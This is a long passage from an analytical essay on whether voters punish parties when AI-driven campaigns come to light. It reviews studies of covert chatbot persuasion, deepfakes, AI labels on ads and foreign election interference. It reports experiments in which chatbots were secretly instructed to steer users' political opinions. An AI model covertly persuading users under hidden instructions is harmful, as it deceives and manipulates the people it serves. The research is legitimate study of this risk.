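| This chatbot has instructions to change your opinion | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 12.6 of 100 | 50% |

The surviving shares may be somewhat too high. People who start near one end of a scale tend to drift toward the middle when asked again, even if nobody has argued with them. In two of these studies, the bot by design always, or nearly always, argued against participants' starting view, so this drift would have counted as persuasion. If drift made up, say, 0.20 of the 1.20 points in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, the chatbot would have persuaded people by only 1.00 point, and the heavy warning, which removed 0.34, would have reduced that effect by 34 percent instead of 28.

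In the invented election, if half of the 2,000 converts stay, the party ends with 48,000 + 1,000 − 500 = 48,500 votes, 500 more than without the campaign. With a penalty of 500 votes, a campaign must win over at least 500 people to break even if they all stay, and at least 1,000 if half of them go back. Exposing the use of AI will therefore rarely undo a campaign's gains unless voters also learn what the AI was for.

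Like the older forewarnings, though, all these warnings came before the conversation, whereas exposure usually comes afterwards.

### Fake videos that work on people who doubt them

An experiment with fake videos matches the timing of exposure more closely, because some participants read a correction after watching. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers, van der Meer, Tulin and Dobber, 2026) reports the experiment, which was run in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Petrova (2026) describes it in detail in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*.

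Participants watched either a real political speech or a deepfake, a video altered with AI to show a politician saying something they never said. In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker of the House, sympathized with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, gave an anti-immigrant monologue. The researchers surveyed the same people three times within a week.

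Viewers in both countries found the fakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, yet they thought less of Pelosi and Buma after watching. Ratings fell most among the politician's supporters, since opponents' ratings were already about as low as they could go. Fact-checks made people believe the videos even less but did not repair the politicians' reputations, and a media literacy warning before the video had almost no effect. American participants who saw the fake twice thought even less of Pelosi, though they did not find it any more believable.

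Showing that an ad is fake therefore may not restore any of its victim's support. The sponsor of an attack ad gains when voters think less of the opponent, so the ad may work nearly as well after exposure. That would apply to the fake videos of James Talarico, which were also far-fetched. But most of the damage to Pelosi and Buma had faded by the end of the week, without a fact-check. On this evidence, a fake video from June would matter little by November unless the sponsor kept repeating it or released new ones close to the vote.

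Fact-checks seem to have worked better in another experiment, with 2,085 people. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found that fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged an innocent politician's reputation and made people less inclined to vote for him or her, while text-only fakes did not. It made no difference whether the video was a deepfake or made with ordinary editing. In the paper's subtitle, Dan describes the harm as "reducible" through journalists' fact-checks. The results may differ because viewers had already guessed that the Pelosi and Buma videos were fake and so learned little from a fact-check, much as people learn little from an AI label on a chatbot. A corruption scandal is easier to believe, so a fact-check has more false beliefs to correct.

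Neither experiment tests whether exposure hurts the party the message was meant to help. In the Pelosi and Buma study, fact-checkers refuted the video's claims, but viewers did not learn who had made the video or which party it was supposed to help.

### How much a hidden chatbot gains in the first place

Exposing an AI campaign can only take back votes that the campaign has won. The best-known estimates of how much AI chatbots shift support for candidates come from experiments that Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025. The experiments covered the 2024 American election and, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. More than 2,000 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a bot that argued for one of them.

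PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that preferences moved by nearly four points after about six minutes with the bot, considerably more than strategists usually see from video ads. Scientific American puts the shift at "a couple of percentage points". Both figures measure movement along a scale, not changed votes. According to the press release from Nature Asia, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the shift of two to four points occurred even with the bot's purpose disclosed. If secrecy doubles the effect, as it did in Britain, a bot that hid its purpose might have moved them by four to eight points.

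That assumes people would have the same conversation if a researcher weren't paying them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people have no particular reason to. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and image features, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for ordinary tasks. After giving participants four weeks to get used to it, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

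For one group, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular unconditional payment to everyone. The chatbot could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fit. A second group used the ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

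Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and one open conversation moved it by 0.36. When a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month was treated as a ballot measure, covert persuasion changed the vote by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation changed it by 21.

The covert campaign had so little effect partly because basic income came up in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations. Forty percent of the group's members never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. But people who did encounter it moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations. The chatbot devoted a median of 54 words to basic income in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one. In a separate test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the bot, which had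 a hidden instruction to present social media favorably. Opinion shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. So hidden persuasion can work when people discuss the topic.

The comparison shows that people can be well aware of a persuasion attempt and still move a long way. Participants rated the open chat 1.55 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them than others rated a chat about autumn, yet they moved by 21 points. The comparison doesn't show that secrecy makes a chatbot less persuasive, because the open conversation was also longer, more focused and much fresher in people's minds when they answered.

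Even the restrained covert version made people slightly more likely than users of the ordinary chatbot to find it biased (by about 0.12 standard deviations) and to feel it was trying to persuade them (0.13). They were also less willing to keep using it (by 0.11), although their trust in it and their actual use had not fallen. This harms the platform even before any journalist exposes the persuasion. The experiment did not test whether a party that benefited would suffer too.

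Going by these numbers, a covert chatbot campaign would probably win few converts, so it would have few to lose if exposed. Suppose all 100,000 voters in the invented election used such a chatbot for eight weeks, and it moved their votes by the same 1 point. The party would gain 1,000 votes. If exposure then sent half of those voters back and drove away 500 loyal supporters, the party would end up where it started. If only one voter in five used the chatbot, the party would gain 200 votes and keep 100 after exposure. Losing the same 500 loyal supporters would then leave it 400 votes worse off than before the campaign.

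Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects in a prominent election, where people's views are harder to change than on basic income. Chatbots also have few natural chances to discuss politics. In the last week of September 2026, only about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude were about elections or voting. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, and either would make the campaign easier to detect.

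## Whether voters punish a party for using AI

In the invented election, the party lost 500 votes because about 1 percent of its supporters left in disgust. The outreach experiment used an unnamed organization, so it couldn't show whether a real party's supporters would do that. The best evidence on real parties comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026), which reports three studies of more than 7,600 Americans, run between April and June 2024. People disapproved when candidates used AI to deceive, but they thought no less of the candidates' party. A 2024 experiment at New York University seems to contradict this, since AI labels on ads made viewers think less of the candidates behind them.

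### Which uses of AI people object to

For the first study, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,199 people selected to resemble the American electorate. Respondents read short descriptions of ways campaigns use AI, drawn at random from a list of 15, and said whether each one worried them and whether it was "not how political campaigns should act." Five of the uses involved internal work, five involved voter outreach and five involved deception. The table gives the share who agreed, meaning they answered above the midpoint of a seven-point scale.

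| Use of AI | Type | Worried | Called it improper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake supporters posting on social media | Deception | 76% | 70% |
| Fake videos or recordings that flatter the campaign's own candidate | Deception | 72% | 69% |
| Fake videos or recordings that discredit an opponent | Deception | 72% | 68% |
| Robocalls posing as the candidate or a volunteer | Deception | 69% | 64% |
| Fake supporters writing to journalists | Deception | 69% | 64% |
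| Lifelike digital characters that talk with voters | Internal work | 68% | 64% |
| Ads tailored to each person | Outreach | 64% | 58% |
| Writing emails, speeches and policy papers | Internal work | 63% | 55% |
| Emails and call scripts tailored to each person | Outreach | 61% | 59% |
| Simulated focus groups | Outreach | 61% | 55% |
| Finding likely donors | Outreach | 58% | 55% |
| Funny fantasy pictures of the candidate | Internal work | 56% | 57% |
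| Predicting which voters to contact | Outreach | 56% | 56% |
| Transcribing meetings and speeches | Internal work | 54% | 53% |
| Planning door-to-door routes | Internal work | 50% | 48% |

Astroturfing on social media, the faking of grassroots support, ranked first on both questions. The digital characters, the closest item on the list to a persuasive chatbot, worried people almost as much as deceptive robocalls did.

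Some of this disapproval is probably about AI in general, since more than half of the respondents were worried about a campaign using it to transcribe a meeting. People who rated AI's risks to society one point higher on a seven-point scale were 0.51 points more worried about its use in campaigns, which is about as large as the gap between deception and outreach (0.50). The survey didn't ask about the same tricks done by hand, such as paying people to pose as supporters, so it can't show how much using AI adds to people's disapproval of the deception.

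### Anger that lands on the technology

The second study split 1,985 people on Prolific into four groups. One read that candidates from all parties use AI to make videos of opponents doing or saying things they never did. Another read about AI drafting emails and speeches, and a third about AI personalizing campaign messages. The control group read nothing.

People who read about deception rated their worry about AI in campaigns at 5.70 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.96 in the control group. Those who read about outreach (4.41) or internal work (4.35) worried less than the control group, perhaps because most Americans think of deepfakes when they hear about AI in politics. Jungherr and colleagues analyzed 3,333 news articles on AI in American elections and found that 64 percent discussed deception, while fewer than 9 percent discussed internal work or outreach.

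Those who read about deception rated the Democratic and Republican parties 0.11 points lower than the control group did, a difference that could be due to chance. Their views of AI changed more. Among them, 38 percent wanted an immediate, temporary ban on developing and using powerful AI systems, compared with 29 percent of the control group. Support for restricting AI in elections rose by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale.

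Jungherr and colleagues conclude that parties have little reason to give up deceptive AI, because the public directs its anger at the technology and its regulation. When a party makes a fake video, everyone who builds or uses AI may bear some of the consequences.

Other results make the nine-point rise less convincing, though. A broader index of support for regulating AI, which included a question about a ban, rose by only 0.20 points, which could be due to chance. In the third study, support for a ban clearly rose only among Democrats, from 28 percent to about 40 percent after they read about Republican deception and to about 35 percent after they read about Democratic deception. Jungherr and colleagues add that public concern often fails to produce laws, as with gun control in the United States.

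### When one party is to blame

Participants in the second study read an accusation against all parties, so they had no particular party to punish. In the third study, Jungherr and colleagues tested accusations against one party at a time. They recruited 4,451 people on Prolific, just under 1,500 each of Democrats, Republicans and Independents. A random third of each group read a paragraph saying that, according to recent reports, Democratic candidates were using AI to make fake videos of their opponents. Another third read the same paragraph about Republican candidates, and the rest read nothing. Everyone then rated both parties from 1 (very unfavorable) to 7 (very favorable).

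The table shows how far readers' answers differed from those of people in the same group who read nothing. The figures come from the appendix to Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke's *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), an earlier version of the paper.

| Readers | Democrats accused: "AI is improper" | Democrats accused: rating of the Democratic Party | Republicans accused: "AI is improper" | Republicans accused: rating of the Republican Party |
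|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | +0.56 | −0.12* | +0.84 | −0.08* |
| Independents | +0.50 | −0.09* | +0.62 | +0.11* |
| Republicans | +0.54 | −0.02* | +0.23 | +0.14* |

*Differences marked with an asterisk are small enough to be chance.*

All three groups disapproved more of AI in campaigns after reading either version, but none clearly lowered its rating of the accused party.

A difference that could be chance doesn't prove that there was no effect, because a small or noisy study can miss a real one. Jungherr and colleagues therefore also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out an effect of a certain size. Before collecting data, they set the smallest effect they would care about at 0.216 standard deviations. For every comparison in the table, the tests ruled out a change that large in either direction.

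A change of 0.216 standard deviations is about 0.29 points on the seven-point scale for Democrats rating their own party, and about 6 points on a 0-to-100 candidate rating with a standard deviation of 28. The tests therefore rule out a very large drop in ratings, but not a penalty large enough to matter in a close election.

Suppose 1 percent of Democrats, roughly the share of loyal supporters who left in the invented election, were disgusted by their party's fake videos. If their rating of the party fell from the control group's average of 5.34 to the minimum of 1, the average rating would fall by only about 0.04 points, too little for the study to detect reliably with its margin of error of about 0.16. If 5 percent reacted that way, the average would fall by 0.22 points, which is still within the range consistent with the data for Democrats (from a fall of 0.28 to a rise of 0.05). For Republicans,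 the data are consistent with a fall of at most 0.03, so a reaction that widespread is unlikely.

### Loyalty as a shield

Jungherr and colleagues had expected a party's supporters to excuse its deceptive use of AI through motivated reasoning, the habit of discounting bad news about one's own side while taking bad news about the other side seriously. Their results partly support this. Compared with Republicans who read nothing, those who read about Republican deception were barely more worried about AI in campaigns (+0.06 points, which could be chance), while those who read about Democratic deception were 0.43 points more worried. Democrats' worry rose by 0.68 points when they read about deception by their own party and by 1.02 points when they read about deception by Republicans.

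Supporters did see their own side's deception as improper. They just didn't let it change what they thought of the party.

Opponents had little room to lower their ratings of the accused party. In the control group, Democrats already rated the Republican Party 1.99 out of 7, and Republicans rated the Democratic Party 2.52.

It is harder to explain why Independents didn't punish either party, because they had no party to protect and their ratings of the Democrats (3.39) and Republicans (2.71) could have fallen further. The study doesn't settle the reason. Independents may already have assumed that parties behave like this, since those in the study tended to agree that campaigns often break the law to win. Or one paragraph about unnamed candidates may be too little to change anyone's view of a party.

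The only clear change in any party's rating was a drop for the opposing party. Republicans who read about Republican deception rated the *Democratic* Party 0.19 points lower. They may have been rallying around their own party, but with 12 comparisons, the chance that at least one would look significant by accident is close to a half (1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46, if the comparisons were independent).

Jungherr and colleagues note that short descriptions may understate how strongly people react to vivid videos and weeks of news coverage. They also warn that the results may not carry over to countries with less polarized politics, where party loyalty protects parties less.

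### Labels on ads by invented candidates

The New York University experiment tested labels on ads. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs the university's Center on Technology Policy, explained in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) that participants watched two ads for invented candidates in invented county commission races, set in real districts. Some candidates appeared to be Republicans, some Democrats, and some had no clear party.

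The ads carried either no label or a label required by state law. Michigan's label says that the video "has been manipulated by technical means" and shows things that did not happen. Florida's says only that generative AI helped create the video. Participants then rated the candidates' appeal and trustworthiness, and the ad's accuracy.

Viewers rated the candidate behind a labeled ad as less trustworthy and less appealing. Brennen called the effects "pretty small," partly because many people never noticed the label. Up to 37 percent of the about 1,000 participants didn't recall any wording about AI, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*.

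Participants marked down candidates of their own party and candidates with no clear party, but not necessarily those of the other party. Brennen's team had predicted the reverse. They attribute the result to people already rating the other party's candidates so low that the label could hardly lower those ratings further. Brennen thought the pattern could matter because political ads rarely change which candidate people choose, but can persuade a candidate's own side to donate and turn out.

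When an attack ad had no label, viewers rated the attacker and the target about equally. When it had one, they rated the attacker lower and the target the same as before. The researchers called this a "backfire effect." Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds* quoted Brennen as saying that people rated the target more trustworthy than the attacker, but that gap came from the attacker's lower rating. The label's failure to help the target fits the deepfake experiment, in which fact-checks did not repair Nancy Pelosi's reputation.

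### The consultants' experiment

The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) later ran a test that can separate the effect of the label from the effect of the AI. Campaigns and Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes a mock ad in which a candidate for mayor promotes himself and contrasts himself with his opponent. The researchers made two versions with the same script, one without AI content and one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions for the candidate. Different people saw each version with or without the label "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence," and recorded their reactions moment by moment.

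Approval of the message fell sharply as soon as the label appeared, even when the ad contained no AI content, so the label itself caused at least part of the drop. Viewers also paid closer attention once the label appeared, which resembles the older experiments in which warned people examined a message more critically. Labels in large type reduced trust, while many people missed labels in small type. Viewers less familiar with technology were more likely to lose trust.

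The consultants have a stake in this result, because many of them make the ads that states want to label. The AAPC's *Meaningful Disclosure Framework* cites the research to argue for more specific labels, such as "Dramatization," over generic AI labels, which it says reduce trust in the messenger. But Campaigns and Elections mostly reports reactions to the message, and someone can doubt an ad without turning against the candidate.

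An academic experiment suggests that the damage may not extend beyond the message itself. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, surveyed 3,861 people from a nationally representative sample. An AI label made a news article about a proposed policy seem less accurate but had limited broader effects. Unlike in the consultants' study, making the use of AI more prominent reduced the harm.

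### Why the findings differ

The New York University and Jungherr experiments differ most directly in how a party's own supporters reacted. In the New York University experiment, viewers gave invented candidates from their own party lower ratings for using AI, while in the Jungherr experiment, Democrats and Republicans did not change their ratings of their own parties.

Part of the explanation is that the experiments made different comparisons. The New York researchers compared people who saw a labeled ad with people who saw it unlabeled. If the ad won the candidate some goodwill and the label canceled it, the candidate's rating would fall even if nobody was angry. Jungherr and colleagues compared people who read an accusation with people who read nothing. Their participants had seen no ad, so any fall in the party's rating would have been a penalty.

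Neither an experiment like the one in New York nor one like Jungherr's can test for backfire. In the invented election, the first would measure a loss of 1.3 points, of which only 0.5 is the penalty. The second would measure only the 0.5-point penalty, and would probably miss it with a few hundred people per group.

However, a loss of persuasiveness can't easily explain the results for attack ads. If the label had only weakened the attack, the target's rating should have recovered, but it didn't, and the attacker's rating fell. The attack may have won the attacker some goodwill that the label then removed, but a penalty for dishonest campaigning seems more likely.

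People also know much more about a party than about an invented candidate. Suppose a voter's opinion is the average of her ratings of everything she knows. If she knows only a candidate's party and his ad, and rates each 60 out of 100, an AI label that she rates 20 lowers her opinion of him to 47. If she has 50 impressions of a party, each rated 60, the same label lowers her opinion of it only to 59. Real opinions aren't simple averages, but the example shows why a label can hurt an unfamiliar candidate while barely affecting a party.

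Responsibility is also clearer for a candidate, because viewers of a labeled ad know whose ad it is. Someone who reads that "candidates from the Republican Party" make fake videos can blame those candidates and still like the party. Neither experiment had an outside group as the sponsor, so neither shows whether voters would excuse a candidate like Ken Paxton for an ad that Citizens for Sanity made.

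The seriousness of the accusation can't explain the gap. Some viewers in New York saw only that generative AI had helped to make the ad. Jungherr's participants read the harsher charge that the videos were "pure fiction," yet the parties kept their ratings.

If this account is right, a penalty is most likely where candidates are little known and party loyalty can't protect them, as in primaries and nonpartisan local races. None of the experiments covered here tested this in a real primary or local race, so it remains an inference. Local candidates and consultants may also be more likely than national ones to use generative AI, according to earlier research cited in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026).

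### Real candidates and real votes

Voters can punish a party for using AI only if they find out, and candidates often don't tell them. Gueorguieva and colleagues ran AI detectors on websites, emails and X posts from a set of 12,977 candidates for American offices between 2023 and 2025. Detectable AI content increased significantly over the period, and campaigns frequently did not disclose it. Bridge Michigan reported that the state had received only one complaint about an ad with undisclosed AI since its labeling law took effect in 2024.

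The candidates in the best-known cases lost, but these cases provide little evidence of why. In the 2025 race for mayor of New York, Andrew Cuomo drew widespread criticism for AI-made ads about Zohran Mamdani, according to FiftyPlusOne. Cuomo lost, but Mamdani had already beaten him in the Democratic primary that June. The Social Science Research Council lists several candidates who used AI openly in 2024. Francis Suarez, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. offered voters chatbot versions of themselves during their presidential campaigns, and Shamaine Daniels in Pennsylvania used a synthetic robocaller. None of them won, but all received wide media coverage, which may have been why some long-shot candidates used AI.

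Comparing more candidates wouldn't solve the problem. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that incumbents' campaigns produced significantly less AI content than challengers' campaigns. Incumbents usually win, so candidates who use AI would lose more often than others even if AI had no effect. A fair comparison would at least have to match candidates by incumbency, money and the partisan lean of their district.

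Some losing candidates instead blame AI that was used against them. Gueorguieva and colleagues mention a Louisiana mayoral candidate who said a deepfake ad against him contributed to his defeat. If he was right, the ad helped his opponent, as intended. But losing candidates have a motive to blame such ads, and his claim doesn't show how many votes the ad changed.

Some AI videos may not be aimed at undecided voters. Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles in 2026, became widely known partly through AI videos in a comic-book style, many made by fans and shared on his accounts. FiftyPlusOne speculates that such videos mainly excite online influencers who already like the candidate, which can bring in followers and donations. A sponsor with that aim might accept losing some local voters.

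Campaign professionals don't act as if any use of AI would hurt them. For *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), AAPC surveyed 213 of its members in March. According to FiftyPlusOne, 59 percent used AI at least weekly, but only 15 percent said that generating creative content had been a valuable use. They seem to use AI mostly for work that voters never see. Sixty-five percent put deepfakes among their top three concerns. Twenty percent of Republican consultants said it would be ethical to produce an entire ad with AI and not tell the public, compared with 11 percent of Democratic consultants.

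None of this work isolates an effect on votes. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) concluded in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* that limited data and poor transparency made it difficult to say how AI affected the 2024 election. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that people overstated AI's influence that year, because mass persuasion is hard and voters' circumstances and identities matter more than what they see online. The same factors would limit a backlash, since it is probably also hard to turn voters against a party with a news story about a fake video.

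A field experiment could provide better evidence. Researchers could mail an accurate account of a candidate's AI ads to randomly chosen precincts, send nothing to others, and compare the official results. Detecting a half-point penalty would take about 157,000 voters in each group if voters were assigned individually. Assigning whole precincts would require more, because neighbors tend to vote alike. That is feasible in a statewide race, but not in most of the local contests where a penalty seems most likely.

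## Whether voters punish a party that a foreign power helped

Candidates often have no part in the ads that help them, as when Citizens for Sanity faked videos of Ken Paxton's opponent. The experiments on AI ads don't show whether voters would blame Paxton for the videos. The closest evidence comes from research on foreign interference in elections, where the sponsor is always an outsider and the candidate may or may not have asked for its help. In political scientists' experiments on partisan electoral interventions, meaning a foreign state's deliberate attempts to help or hurt one side, voters get angry at the foreign state, and much angrier when it helps the other side. A candidate who asked for the help keeps most of the party's voters but loses some, possibly enough to decide a close election.

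The findings from these experiments only partly carry over to AI campaigns. None of the scenarios involves AI. A voter may also resent a foreign government for taking any part in her country's election, whereas American law allows a domestic group like Citizens for Sanity to run ads. Voters would therefore probably react less strongly if a domestic sponsor did the same thing, although nobody seems to have compared the two directly. Participants also learned only that somebody had intervened and never saw the messages. In terms of the invented election, the researchers compared group D (the revelation only) with group A (nothing), so they could find a penalty but not a backfire.

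### An imaginary election in 2024

In *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention*, the political scientists Tomz and Weeks (2020) asked 2,948 American adults in March and April 2018 to imagine the 2024 presidential election. Each participant read about either China, Turkey or Pakistan. The study did not include Russia, and Americans were still arguing about its 2016 election interference.

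Tomz and Weeks randomly assigned people to one of four versions of events. In the endorsement version, a foreign government said it strongly preferred one candidate and hoped that candidate would win. In the threat version, it also said it would "rethink its economic and military relationships" with the United States if the opponent won. In the action version, its agents helped one side by giving $50 million to the campaign, spreading embarrassing lies or embarrassing but true information about the opponent on social media, or hacking voting machines to add votes. In the control version, there had been a rumor of a foreign plan, but the rumor was false and the country had stayed out.

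Whenever the country backed a candidate, that candidate won. Participants had to answer short questions along the way, such as which candidate the country preferred, so they probably took in much more than most people do from a news story.

At the end, participants said whether they approved of the country's behavior. In the control group, 5 percent disapproved. Tomz and Weeks (2019), in *What Americans really think about foreign interference in U.S. elections*, report how much higher disapproval was in the other groups. The figures in the table are those increases added to the 5 percent.

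| What the foreign country did | Share who disapproved of its behavior |
|---|---|
| Stayed out | 5% |
| Endorsed a candidate | 40% |
| Endorsed a candidate and threatened consequences | 57% |
| Spread damaging but true information | 80% |
| Spread lies | 86% |
| Hacked voting machines | 90% |
| Gave money to the campaign | 91% |

Of the actions Tomz and Weeks tested, spreading lies on social media is the closest match to running a network of AI-run fake accounts. People objected to true information almost as much as to lies, and the 6-point gap could be chance. If people were divided evenly among the four versions and then among the four actions, only about 185 read about each action. In the experiments on AI in campaigns, by contrast, deception bothered people most. A foreign government that used AI to spread accurate but damaging facts would probably cause nearly as much anger as one that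 used it to lie.

People disapproved much less of endorsements and threats, which the country made in public, than of actions such as giving money or hacking machines, which authorities had to trace back to it. Secrecy may explain part of that gap, but these actions are also more serious interference than a statement, and this design can't separate the two explanations.

### A double standard

Anger at the foreign country depended heavily on which side it had helped. Disapproval among Democrats rose by 53 points when the country endorsed the Republican and by 26 when it endorsed the Democrat. Threats raised it by 71 and 38 points, respectively. Republicans had the same double standard in reverse, and it persisted when the country gave money, spread information or hacked machines.

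The angriest people were therefore those whose candidate had lost to the one the foreign country favored. Few of them would have voted for the favored candidate anyway, so their anger would lose that candidate very few votes.

The 26-point rise is more relevant to a penalty, because these are Democrats who disapproved of an endorsement of their own candidate. But they were disapproving of the behavior of China, Turkey or Pakistan, and a Democrat could resent China for speaking up and think no worse of a candidate who never asked it to. Tomz and Weeks asked participants about the country, about punishing it, and about the election, but they analyzed no questions about the candidate. Their results show that voters blame a foreign state for help nobody is said to have requested, but not how much of that blame extends to the candidate.

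The possible punishments ranged from cutting off diplomatic relations to a military strike. People were more willing to retaliate when the foreign country had sided with the opposing party. They rejected a military response even when their own party had been the target.

### Distrust after the revelation

Participants also said whether they would trust the result and whether they would lose faith in American democracy. Democrats' trust and faith dropped by 22 to 45 points when the country endorsed the Republican or made threats on the Republican's behalf, but barely moved when it did the same for the Democrat. Republicans again showed a similar double standard. The actions reduced trust and faith even more than endorsements and threats did, and partisans still reacted more strongly when the country helped the other party.

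The Republican always won when the foreign country backed the Republican, so some of this reaction may be disappointment at losing. The control group helps account for that, because its members read about an election that a randomly chosen Democrat or Republican had won without foreign help.

Trust fell even though an endorsement can't change the vote count. The scenario also included no evidence that the endorsement had changed anyone's mind, only a mention that observers had begun to debate whether it might have. A newspaper that reveals a small AI campaign after a close election could therefore damage trust in the result even if the campaign, like the covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment, had persuaded almost nobody.

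Most of that damage falls on people other than the beneficiary, who has already won. It might even help the beneficiary's party in the next election, since Republicans would gain ground if some disillusioned Democrats stopped voting. This is an inference, and anger at an election that looked stolen could just as easily bring people out to vote.

Some sponsors may want to spread distrust for its own sake. Tomz and Weeks conclude that interference can divide and weaken an adversary without provoking as much public demand for retaliation as a conventional military attack would. A foreign state with that aim loses little when a journalist exposes its campaign, and might welcome the exposure. A careless AI campaign that investigators easily detect could suit it well. A penalty that falls on the candidate would not deter such a sponsor, especially if it doesn't much care who wins.

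### The same split in Lebanon and Tunisia

The double standard also appears outside the American system of two entrenched parties. Corstange and Marinov (2012), in *Taking Sides in Other People's Elections*, ran a survey experiment in Lebanon after the 2009 parliamentary elections, in which the United States and Iran favored rival coalitions. They distinguished between a partisan stance, in which an outside power backs one slate of candidates, and a process stance, in which it supports a fair vote, whoever wins.

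Corstange and Marinov predicted that a partisan message would polarize opinion and that a process message would moderate it. The partisan message had the predicted effect. People whose side the foreign country supported wanted closer relations with it, and people on the other side wanted more distant ones.

Sarah Bush and Lauren Prather reported similar results in the journal *International Organization* in 2020, from surveys in Tunisia and the United States. People's support for economic ties with a foreign country depended strongly on whether that country had sided with their party or against it.

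Supporters of a party that a foreign power helped may not only forgive that power but like it more. That makes them less likely to leave the party over the help, at least if the party didn't ask for it. Something similar could happen with a domestic sponsor. If a billionaire's AI chatbots help a party win, its supporters may like the billionaire more, while everyone else wants stricter rules on billionaires.

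### When the candidate asked for the help

Voters can more easily hold a candidate responsible for foreign help if the candidate asked for it. In June 2019 ABC News asked President Donald Trump whether he would take information on his opponents from a foreign government such as Russia or China. Trump answered, "I think I'd take it," then partly retracted the remark in another interview. Democrats in Congress called the comments appalling, and fewer Republicans spoke out. The following month, Trump asked Ukraine's president to look into Joe Biden, who was running for the Democratic nomination, and the House of Representatives later impeached Trump over the request.

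*(When) Would Voters Punish Candidates for Seeking Foreign Help to Win an Election?* (Tomz and Weeks, 2025) describes experiments from 2023 that measured how seeking foreign help affects support for a candidate. Participants, who were representative of American adults, read about a presidential candidate who had asked a foreign country for an endorsement, political ads or an investigation into the opponent. Tomz and Weeks compared support for this candidate with support for the same candidate when the scenario mentioned no request.

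Even when there was no doubt that their candidate had asked for foreign help, 73 percent of Democrats and 76 percent of Republicans still preferred that candidate. Democrats were about as forgiving as Republicans, despite Democratic outrage over the Ukraine call. As in the 2018 survey, people judged the other party's candidate much more harshly for the same behavior.

Some of the other 27 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans would not have preferred their party's candidate even without the request. If 80 percent of each party's voters prefer its candidate when nobody mentions foreign help, the request reduces the candidate's support by 7 points among Democrats and 4 among Republicans. If 90 percent do, the losses are 17 and 14 points. Tomz and Weeks call the defections "small in absolute terms" but large enough to swing an election. The quoted description fits the smaller losses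 better.

The losses came from moderate swing voters and from members of the candidate's own party who found the request bad enough to withdraw their support. The other party's supporters accounted for almost none of the losses, because they weren't going to vote for the candidate anyway.

In the invented election, even the smallest of these losses would make the hidden campaign backfire, even if every convert stayed. A fall from 80 to 76 percent means that one supporter in 20 leaves, so a party with 48,000 supporters would lose 2,400 votes, more than the 2,000 the campaign had won. But this assumes that every voter hears about the request and believes it, as in the experiment. If only a quarter of the party's supporters hear about it, 600 leave. If half of the 2,000 converts stay, the party then ends up with 48,400 votes, 400 more than without the campaign.

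The partisans in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* were more forgiving of their own side's fake videos. One reason may again be that people give up on a single candidate more easily than on a party. The outcomes also differ, since preferring one of two candidates is closer to voting than rating a party from 1 to 7. People may also think asking a foreign government for help is worse than faking a video.

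No experiment described here compares a candidate who asked for help with one who received the same help without asking. The comparison has to rely on two surveys five years apart, one measuring anger at the country and the other support for the candidate. A better test would describe the same foreign social media operation to every participant and vary only the candidate's role. Each would read that the candidate had either requested it, known about it and kept quiet, or condemned it. Knowing and keeping quiet may be the most common case in real life, and it is close to what Trump told ABC News he might do.

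### What makes a request cost more or less

The people who withdrew their support thought a candidate who asked for foreign help was less ethical and less competent, and that the candidate's policies were further from their own. This last reason could matter for AI campaigns. A voter who hears that a candidate sought China's help may suspect that the candidate will be soft on China. Likewise, a voter who hears that an AI company's chatbots were promoting a candidate at the candidate's request may suspect that the candidate will go easy on AI companies, even if the voter has no objection to AI.

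Candidates lost less support for asking allies such as Canada or the United Kingdom for help than for asking countries such as China or Russia. They lost more support when they promised something in return, such as a trade deal or a diplomatic visit, than when they only asked. Both results fit the suspicion that foreign help will influence policy, since a promise to a hostile power is the clearest sign that the candidate will put another country's interests first.

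Candidates can also limit the damage afterwards. In some scenarios, leaders of the candidate's party defended the request, and in others they cast doubt on whether it had happened. Even after the other side replied, both responses reduced the punishment compared with the scenario in which nobody disputed the facts or made excuses. Tomz and Weeks note that a candidate who chose an ally, avoided any obvious deal, found party leaders willing to help and stressed the uncertainty could keep most of the benefit of foreign help with little punishment from voters.

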